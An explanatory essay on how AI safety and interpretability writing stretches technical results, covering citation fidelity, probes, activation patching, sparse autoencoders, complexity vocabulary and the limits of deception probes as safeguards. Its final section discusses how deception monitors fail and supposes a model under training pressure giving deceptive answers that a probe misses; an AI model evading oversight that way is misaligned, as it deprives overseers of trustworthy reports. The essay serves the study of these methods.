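# How technical results get stretched beyond their claims in AI safety writing

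## What a citation asserts, and how it can exceed its source

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Much of its literature debates whether any way of training or monitoring a powerful system will keep it under control. Writers on both sides draw on technical results, many of them from interpretability and computational complexity theory. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. Writers use an experiment on one model, or a theorem about an idealised machine, to support a conclusion about real systems, including some that nobody has built yet. When they cite these results,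 they often claim more than the experiment or theorem established.

A writer who cites a source for a statement asserts both the statement and that the source supports it. Readers who do not look up the source have only the writer's word for that support. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) call a citation that does not support the statement it accompanies a quotation error. The term covers paraphrase as well as direct quotation, but not bibliographic slips such as a wrong year. Support also comes in degrees, and a citation's fidelity is how fully the source supports the statement. The paper surveyed 2,648 researchers, each of whom judged a real citation of their own article, and almost a third answered that their article supported the statement only in part.

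### The four parts of a technical result

A technical result consists of what the researchers measured or proved, the method they used, the scope conditions (the models, data, assumptions and definitions under which the result holds) and the limits they stated. Writers can omit any of these when they cite the result, and each omission changes the claim differently.

In an invented example, a team feeds one mid-sized language model 2,000 short English sentences about geography, half of them true and half false. The team records the numbers the model's internal units produce as it processes each sentence, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the sentence is true. The probe is right 94% of the time on new sentences of the same kind. The team adds that it did not examine falsehoods the model itself produces.

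| Part the writer drops | The citing sentence | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| What the team measured | "A probe can tell with 94% accuracy when the model is lying." | The truth of sentences the team supplied has become the honesty of the model. |
| Method | "The team found where the model decides what is true." | A correlation has become an account of how the model works. The probe could succeed even if the model never used those numbers. |
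| Scope conditions | "Probes separate true from false statements in language models with 94% accuracy." | One model, one subject and one language have become all of them. |
| Stated limits | "In one model, a probe separated true from false statements about geography with 94% accuracy." | Every word is accurate, but a reader in search of a lie detector does not learn that nobody tried it on lies. |

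A writer who drops all four ends up claiming that "researchers can detect when AI systems lie", and the citation still leads to a paper that does report 94%.

Theorems have the same structure, with definitions and assumptions in place of models and data. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but doesn't establish whether a particular machine satisfies them.

### Where the claim grows

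Sometimes a paper itself contains an overclaim, a statement by its own authors that is stronger than their evidence. Overclaims tend to appear in the abstract and introduction, where authors compete for attention. For *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from those parts of 872 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. Eight language models scored each claim against the evidence in the body of its paper, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A graded scale suits overclaims because they usually generalise too far or rest on too few experiments, and are seldom outright false. The scores are rough. When two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

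Readers take "state of the art" to mean that a new model is better than its rivals across most tasks, but the evidence is often a slightly higher average score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models lacked at least one property that readers would assume, such as a meaningful margin or a consistent lead across tasks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers in and around the field, call it regrettably commonplace in interpretability to conflate hypotheses with conclusions. A later writer who repeats an overclaim word for word matches the abstract but still misstates the evidence.

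Miscitation happens one step later, when a writer goes beyond or contradicts a source that may have been careful. In the best-known case, from medicine, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter in 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) recount in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* that other authors had cited the letter more than 600 times by 2017, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. Fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting, which limited the scope of the finding. Respondents to the survey by Wakeling and colleagues reported smaller distortions of the same sort. One had described a process that occurs in young subjects, and the citing authors did not mention the subjects' age. Another had reported a strong correlation, which the citing authors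 presented as causation.

A claim can grow much stronger as it passes through a chain of papers, even if each writer changes it only a little. One author calls a finding suggestive, the next cites that author for what the finding "showed", and a third cites the second for an established fact. Such chains depend on what bibliographers call empty citations, in which a writer cites a paper that only repeats a claim from elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for a type of lung surgery, found this pattern among 51 follow-up studies and described it with a phrase from the neurologist Steven Greenberg: "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone". *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation through networks of hundreds and thousands of documents, looking for paths that ended in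 a document that gave no source for the claim or did not contain it. Citing an intermediate paper seems to reduce accuracy even when the writer also cites the original. Chen and colleagues found that writers who cite both report the original slightly less faithfully than writers who cite only the original.

### Fair ways to go beyond a source

A writer can go further than a source without misusing it, for example by labelling an analogy as an analogy so that readers know what the mathematics covers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge, and compared this with a formal game from complexity theory. They then wrote that these arguments "are analogies only", and that they did not expect practical learning algorithms to match the power of the formal game.

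Extrapolation is fair on the same terms. In the geography example, a writer might say, "The probe worked on sentences that its makers supplied to one model. It hasn't been tested on the lies of larger models, but if it also works on those, it could serve as an alarm." The reader can reject that condition without doubting the source. A citation used only for motivation has even less to support. A writer can back up "several groups have begun to study lie detection" by citing papers on lie detection, whatever those papers found.

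Citations of this last type are common. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 47% of respondents judged that the citing authors had used their article for background. Background citations also drew more complaints of oversimplification than any other type (27.2%, compared with 15% for citations of a tool or method), which weakens the excuse that a citation was only background. Simplifying isn't wrong in itself, though. Among respondents who thought a citation oversimplified their article, 43.7% still considered it appropriate. A fair citing sentence lets the reader distinguish what the source supports from what the writer has added.

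### The tools of interpretability

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are the network's activations, and almost every interpretability method reads or changes them.

To build a probe, researchers label a set of inputs for some concept (true or false, polite or rude) and train a simple classifier to predict the label from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat probing results only as hypotheses.

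Researchers test what causes a model's behaviour by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another. Suppose they insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the swapped activations matter to the difference between the two answers. The test doesn't show how the model handles what the two prompts have in common, such as the need to answer with a city. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers delete activations, typically by setting them to zero, and see what stops working. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction, such as towards refusing a request.

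Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they found single units in a network that responded to several unrelated things, and they wanted better building blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a mixture of entries from a large learned dictionary, and it is trained to keep most entries switched off for any one input. Researchers then name an entry after looking at the inputs that switch it on. The rewriting loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

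People usually call a dictionary entry a feature, but *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists several rival uses of the word: a single unit, a direction in activation space, a dictionary entry or a node in a circuit. Two papers can therefore both report "a feature for refusal" and mean different objects, supported by different evidence. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers usually find one by patching parts of the network and keeping those that affect performance on the task.

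### The vocabulary of complexity

Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, *n*. Growth like *n*² or *n*³ is polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. For an input of size 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although some problems outside P can be solved in practice and some problems in P take far too long to solve.

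NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, however long it takes to find that evidence. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even if the puzzle was hard to solve. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

PSPACE limits a program's memory but not its running time. A program can run for an exponential number of steps by reusing a modest amount of memory, so the class contains all of NP and some very hard problems. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

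Most hardness theorems are worst-case results. A proof that no fast method solves a problem rules out only methods that succeed on every input, so it may have no bearing on the inputs people meet in practice. Timetabling is a hard problem in general, for example, but a school can draw up its exam timetable every year without trouble. The extreme case is an undecidable problem, for which no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem, deciding whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable. His theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but we can still tell that particular programs will stop, such as one that prints a single word and then exits.

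### Why these two fields stretch easily

Few readers of a policy paper can rerun a patching experiment or follow a reduction between complexity classes. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters, but evidence from scholarship more broadly suggests that it does. In about 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences, Chen and colleagues found that citations were more faithful to their sources when authors cited work in their own field or cited themselves. This is a correlation, and they suggest familiarity as the likely cause. AI safety writers often cite across fields, as when a governance researcher needs a theorem or a theorist needs an experiment.

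The vocabulary adds to the problem because its technical terms are also ordinary words with stronger meanings. To an interpretability researcher, "this layer encodes honesty" may mean that a probe can read honesty from the layer. To most people it means that honesty is stored there and affects what the model does. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims could be read as causally stronger than the evidence allowed. "Proves" and "verifies" are open to the same misreading. A theorist proves a result by deriving it from assumptions, but in a newspaper "proved" means true of the world. A verifier in complexity theory checks a formal certificate, which is a much smaller task than a government verifying that a system is safe.

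The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint about AI in 1976, when he criticized colleagues for giving their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Such labels came to be known as wishful mnemonics, and McDermott thought that programmers who used them would mislead themselves first. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies the point to current systems and warns that convenient shorthand can shape how experts think as well as what the public believes. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) goes further and accuses researchers of keeping the psychological force of a word such as "reasoning", then retreating to a narrow technical sense when someone presses them. That may be true in some cases, but the evidence can be explained without it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap in interpretability to a young field's unsettled terminology, though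 readers will be misled whichever explanation is right.

Avoiding words that have both an everyday and an exact technical sense would not help much. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, discusses another such word, "memorization", and cautions against dismissing these terms as mere fallacies. Readers have to learn the mechanism a metaphor names to judge whether the metaphor is accurate.

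## How a measured effect inside a model becomes a claimed mechanism

An interpretability experiment measures what researchers can read from a network's activations, or how the output changes when they alter those activations. Researchers often describe the result as a mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that produce a behaviour and how they do so. "This layer computes refusal" and "we found the circuit for arithmetic" are claims about mechanisms. A measurement supports such claims only when combined with further evidence or assumptions.

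### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association (do A and B occur together?), the second is intervention (does B change when someone changes A?), and the third is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

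Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models, using refusal as their example. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and users sometimes find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass the training.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "The model represents refusal here," or "this layer computes refusal." |
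| Intervention | Does the rate of refusal change when researchers change these activations? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested." | "This is the refusal mechanism," or "this will work on new jailbreaks." |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have made it refuse? | "In this run, that change would have caused a refusal." | The same statement about other prompts. |

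To test whether a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refused each one, and train a probe on the activations. If the probe succeeds, knowing the activations *h* improves a guess about the outcome *y*, or *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*). The probe could succeed even if the layer plays no part in refusal. For example, an earlier layer might detect aggressive wording and influence both the probed layer's activations and, by another route, the decision to refuse.

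For the second question, researchers overwrite the activations with a chosen value, leave the rest of the computation alone and compare refusal rates. Pearl writes this as *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where "do" means that *h* is set directly, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. If refusal still changes, aggressive wording in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The result covers only the prompts and replacement values they tried.

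The third question concerns a single run. Pearl answers it in three steps. He infers the background conditions of that run from what happened, makes the change, and predicts the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching carries out only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore claims about interventions, worded as counterfactuals.

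This seems too strict for questions about a neural network's raw activations, but it makes more sense for questions about concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, treats a network together with its inputs as a complete causal model, because the code fixes how every activation follows from earlier ones. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting point. But to find out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as less harmful, researchers need to know which activations stand for harmfulness and which should stay as they were, and the code doesn't label them.

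### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several explanations. Identification means showing that the evidence rules out the rival explanations as well as fitting the favoured one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet separates them. Until someone tests them with a magnet, a researcher can only report that either filing could be the magnetised one.

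Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." An explanation is validated when it passes a test, for example when a circuit reproduces the full model's answers, but identification requires a reason why passing that test should single out this explanation. In their account, a causal claim based on activation patching rests on three assumptions: that the chosen components include all the relevant pathways, that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally idle, and that the score used to measure behaviour reflects the property of interest. Papers rarely state these assumptions, and none of the 30 in their larger audit had a section devoted to them.

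### The steps from measurement to mechanism

The most familiar step is to claim that a model uses a concept because a probe can decode it from the model's activations. A successful probe establishes only that some classifier can recover the concept with a small error rate. Many classifiers can reach the same accuracy while reading different directions in the activations, and researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which of those directions, if any, matters to the network. Probes can even learn randomly assigned labels. In earlier work that Joshi and colleagues review, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the importance of the property to the model's task.

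A second step is to treat a sufficient set of components as a necessary one. If researchers patch a set of components *S* and the average output shifts, they have shown that intervening on *S* is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model needs *S*. When researchers ablate a component that seemed important, the behaviour often survives because other components compensate, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. Ablation can therefore mislead in the opposite direction, since a component may contribute to the behaviour in normal operation even if removing it changes nothing. To distinguish the two claims, researchers can patch both ways, restoring *S* in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient and corrupting *S* in a normal run to test whether it is necessary.

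Redundancy also undermines the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit". Circuit discovery shows that a suitable set of components exists, but "the" implies that it is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals *X*.

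If a researcher deletes either *A* or *B*, the remaining unit still reproduces the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single answer, because the two one-unit circuits are the same size and swapping the units leaves the network unchanged. The researcher can rule out both circuits by forcing each unit to 1 in turn while *X* is 0. When *A* is forced to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only *A* in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units. Richer interventions can therefore shrink the list of rival circuits, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate them.

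Steering results can lead writers to conclude that a model represents a concept when the evidence shows only that the model can be steered. Researchers add a vector *v* to the activations with strength α and find that *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h* + α*v*)) varies with α. They have found a way to influence the behaviour. The claim that the model represents honesty along *v* goes further, because it means that the model's own computation uses that direction for honesty. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or change the output through a pathway that the network does not ordinarily use.

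The name of the vector also depends on the examples used to find it. If the honest texts in a training set are also more formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit the vector equally well. Researchers can strengthen the claim that it represents honesty by testing it on other texts, where the honest ones are not more formal, and by checking that it doesn't affect unrelated behaviour.

For sparse autoencoders, the tempting step goes from a low reconstruction loss to the model's true features. In its standard form, training looks for an encoder φ and a decoder ψ that minimise

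E‖*a* − ψ(φ(*a*))‖² + λ‖φ(*a*)‖₁

Here φ(*a*) is the list of dictionary entries for the activations *a*, and ψ turns that list back into activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations and the second penalises active entries, with λ setting the balance. The first term alone cannot single out one dictionary, because scrambling the entries reversibly and building the unscrambling into the decoder would leave the error unchanged.

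The second term rules out many of these alternatives, but more than one may remain, and even a single remaining one may not match the concepts the network uses. A match requires φ(*a*) = **PD***c*, meaning that the entries of φ(*a*) equal the underlying concepts *c* except for their order (**P**) and scale (**D**). Mathematicians have proved that this can happen under extra conditions, such as enough independent variation among the concepts in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, no method that uses only that text can separate them.

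Any of these claims can fail when extended from the tested prompts to all prompts. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory, called transportability, of when a causal finding in one setting carries over to another. Interpretability researchers seldom apply it. Joshi and colleagues list cases in which findings did not carry over: edits to a model's stored facts that reverted when someone paraphrased the question, steering vectors that were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that broke down when the data changed.

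### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so a method that finds a rich explanation in it must be picking up something other than learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early Google language model, after randomising its weights. Without a correction for multiple tests, many patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. The correction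 removes those correlations, but it does not solve the problem for probes, which predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance.

For a fairer comparison, the paper trained probes on the ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. Its test counts how many random copies score at least as well as the trained model:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that match or beat it) / (100 + 1)

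A layer of the trained model passes the usual 5% threshold only if at most four random copies match it. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none passed this test, though the later layers came closer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed.

A random network scores well because it scrambles its input without erasing it. Each word still produces its own pattern of numbers, and words like "awful" reveal a lot about a review's sentiment. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. They contain it, but much of it was already available in the input.

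A third experiment shows that the control can also confirm a finding. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The numbers that the model assigns to words before its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network it was well above the random baseline. The claim that the model has learned some geography therefore holds, though most of the information the probes use is present before the first layer.

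Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), with three random versions of each. One had all its weights replaced by noise with the same average and spread, another kept its trained word representations but had everything else replaced, and the third was the model before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

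The researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and sampled 100 dictionary entries from each. A language model described the text that activated each entry, then judged whether the words marked in various passages fitted that description. An entry counts as interpretable if its description lets the model tell correct marks from incorrect ones. In the largest model studied, entries from the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low. Earlier work on one-layer networks had also found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

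This is probably because simple entries score well. An entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and random networks produce many of these. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, which suggests increasingly abstract features, but not in random ones. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders capture anything beyond what a random network offers, though they state that they do not claim autoencoders fail to do so.

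The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which reads as a claim about the tool itself. The current title, which is about the scores, fits the evidence better. Later papers, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still list it under the first title, so readers who rely on reference lists will see the broader claim.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

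Random networks show that a method can find an explanation where there is little to explain. A trained network can pose the opposite problem by having too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. They trained the first, which had two hidden layers of three units each, on exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

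Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed the function without error. They then identified the logical operations (and, or, and so on) that each unit could be performing, given its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with those activations, for a total of 45,543.

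Other researchers start from a hypothesis about the algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. They test the match causally, by changing a step in the hypothesised algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the two outputs agree. One team tested two of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that its network could in principle have implemented. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 locations.

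The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for hypothesised algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was left unused, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

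The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so some of the 45,543 explanations differ only in where they place the algorithm. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but that network is still far smaller than a modern system. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not appear in large models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale should have to show that it does.

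### A patch that works by an idle route

Interventions sit on a higher rung than probes, which makes their failures more surprising. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined a refined form of patching in which researchers replace only part of a component's activations. In the simplest case, they replace the part that lies along one direction *v* and leave everything else unchanged. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the activations from two runs, the patched version of the second is

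*x*_B + (*v*·*x*_A − *v*·*x*_B) *v*

When the output changes to match the first run, it is natural to conclude that the network stores the relevant information along *v*.

An invented example with two activations shows how this can go wrong. The first activation differs between the runs but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second has a strong effect on the output, but it is 0 in both runs, so the pathway it controls is inactive. The activations are (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. A researcher looking for an effective direction tries the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The formula adds (1, 1) to run B's activations and gives (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, which it wasn't in either run, and the output changes.

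The researcher measured a real causal effect but explained it incorrectly. The runs differed in a number that the network ignores, and the output changed because the patch switched on a pathway that the network was not using. Replacing both numbers with those from run A would not have changed the output, because the second number would have stayed at 0. The patch violates the second of the three assumptions that Lin and Liu list for this method, that patching does not switch on an idle pathway.

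The paper demonstrates the illusion in a real language-model task, where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. This doesn't show that every successful patch is an illusion. Comparing the patch's effect with the effect of patching the whole component would have revealed this one.

### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many entries a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has. If the entries were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should add the units a smaller one missed and leave the rest unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested this by moving entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model, a technique called stitching.

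Some of the transplanted entries could replace entries in the smaller dictionary that behaved similarly. The others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance when added to it, which means they carried information it had lacked. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the entries were missing from the smaller dictionary. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and failing to find a dangerous concept in it does not show that the model lacks the concept.

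A larger dictionary captures more, but it also merges things that a smaller one kept separate. When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary, many of them broke down into combinations of simpler entries, much as an entry for "Paris" might break down into "France" and "city".

Leask and colleagues conclude that their results "cast doubt" on the belief in a unique and complete set of units, but add that autoencoders may still be useful if researchers choose a size that suits the task. Lin and Liu, who also criticise overstated results, cite this work but make a stronger claim. They write that if no such set exists, the dictionary is arbitrary up to rotation and attributing behaviour to single entries is unjustified. The stitching experiments do not establish that. Most rotations of a dictionary would ruin its sparsity, and switching off an entry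 can have a measurable effect even if the entry is not a basic unit.

### Whether the evidence adds up

A researcher might accept that each test is weak but hope that several together are strong. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Using short tasks such as adding clock times, Quirke tested whether removing a head hurt performance on the task, whether a probe could read the task from the head, and whether restoring the original activation repaired the damage. Quirke then tested whether the activation would carry the computation into a different prompt.

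The clearest case was in Qwen, where removing five attention heads harmed time arithmetic much more than any other task. Restoring the most important head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head is involved in time arithmetic, and a paper might well have said that it selects the operation.

Quirke then took the head's activation from an addition prompt and inserted it into a matching subtraction prompt. This made the answer that addition would give more likely, by 1.209 on a logarithmic scale. But inserting an activation from another subtraction prompt, which should not have had this effect, raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something broad about the prompt's context rather than an instruction to add.

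None of the heads the study tested passed all four tests, though only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test. The method recovered portable instructions in a setting where earlier work had found them, so it can detect them. It may still have missed instructions spread over other components, and Quirke does not claim that no portable instructions exist.

### Replies from interpretability researchers

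Some wording may seem overstated only because readers don't know the field's conventions. Among specialists, "encodes" can be shorthand for "is decodable from", and "the circuit" can mean only "the circuit we found". Joshi and colleagues accept that the terms can be read this way. Their pilot study measured what the words could convey, not what the authors meant, and they ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper in their sample described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm a network had learned, and several groups have since replicated its results.

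However, only readers who know the field will recognize such language as shorthand, and plainer words are available. Another paper in the sample said that a model "stores" facts in certain places, but also that those places "mediate" its factual predictions, which is what the experiments had shown.

Authors may write "the circuit" in a paper's abstract and acknowledge in the discussion that there could be others. It's hard to say how often this happens. Annotators in the pilot study noted an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims whose wording could overstate the evidence, but the scheme had no separate entry for qualifications made elsewhere in the paper. When authors do include such a hedge, they have done part of their duty, and a later writer who cites only the abstract is responsible for omitting it.

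Pragmatists question whether the mechanism matters at all. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by results on those tasks. On this view, finding 85 circuits is not a problem if each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the type of patching that Makelov and colleagues criticised made a similar argument, that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour, whichever pathway the patch works through.

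Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the ultimate goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more favorable to pragmatism but adds that a test of usefulness needs a random baseline as much as a test of truth does.

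The pragmatists have the stronger argument when the task is narrow and the conditions of use are known. Wide testing can justify some confidence that a method will generalise even if nobody has identified the mechanism, and Joshi and colleagues concede that it provides part of the support needed. Their own proposal relies on proofs of identification, whose assumptions about the data may not hold for a real model, and they have yet to show that their framework predicts failures.

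When a method has to work in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand, the case for relying on it needs something besides its test record, such as an understanding of why it works. A company that steers a customer-service model towards politeness can test it on thousands of customer-service prompts, but nobody can test a deception monitor for future systems on those systems until they exist.

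## Interpretability findings cited as evidence that a safeguard works

People who propose a deception monitor for future AI systems have to rely on findings from current models. For example, a probe might have separated honest answers from deceptive ones in a single open model. The proposers then argue that a monitor built on this finding will keep AI safe, but the experiment supports only a small part of that argument.

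### What a design needs beyond the finding

Suppose a company plans to run a deception probe on every answer its model gives and send flagged answers to a human reviewer. Even if the probe works exactly as published, the plan depends on the probe also covering the relevant kinds of deception, transferring to the setting where the company uses it, having a low error rate, and continuing to work under training pressure.

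Coverage means that the probe responds to the kinds of deception that could do serious harm. Researchers usually train probes on lies that a model tells when instructed to, such as a false statement about a capital city. But a system could hide a plan from its developers without ever stating a falsehood.

Transfer means the probe keeps working when the company updates the model or users do things the researchers didn't try. A probe is a set of weights fitted to one network's activations, so a new model needs at least new tests and probably a new probe.

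The error rate has to be low enough for the volume of traffic. If a model answers a million questions a day and almost all of its answers are honest, an error rate that looks excellent in a paper can produce more false alarms than reviewers can check.

Once developers act on a probe's alarms, it matters whether the probe still works under training pressure. If they penalise the model whenever the probe fires, training favours any change that stops it firing. The model could start answering honestly, or it could give deceptive answers whose activations the probe doesn't detect. Developers can create the same pressure by accident if they keep whichever version of the model sets off the fewest alarms.

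A writer can argue for each premise, but needs evidence beyond the original finding. Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should think the plan only about 41% likely to work (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), even with no doubts about the finding. Sharkey and colleagues include monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the goals of interpretability, and write that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of these goals.

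### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained two deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained one on facts that the model was told to complete honestly or deceptively, and the other on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. According to *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

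Gupta and colleagues then measured how much this matters, using prompts that lead the model to state falsehoods or talk about lying without trying to fool the user. Any alarm on these prompts is therefore a false positive. In one prompt, the model plays a game of "wrong answers only". In another, it is an actor rehearsing the part of a student who gives a teacher a made-up excuse. In a third, it translates a deceptive message into Spanish.

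| Harmless task | False positives, probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | False positives, probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien; paraphrasing or translating a deceptive message | under 36% | under 36% |

These probes can't distinguish a lie from an actor's line, so they aren't evidence that anyone can read a model's intent to deceive. The results don't show that deception probes fail in general. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under these conditions, and say it may not apply to other training data or other models. One of the probes was also trained on incomplete factual statements but stress-tested on whole responses, which may have affected its results. False positives also don't show how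 many real deceptions a detector catches.

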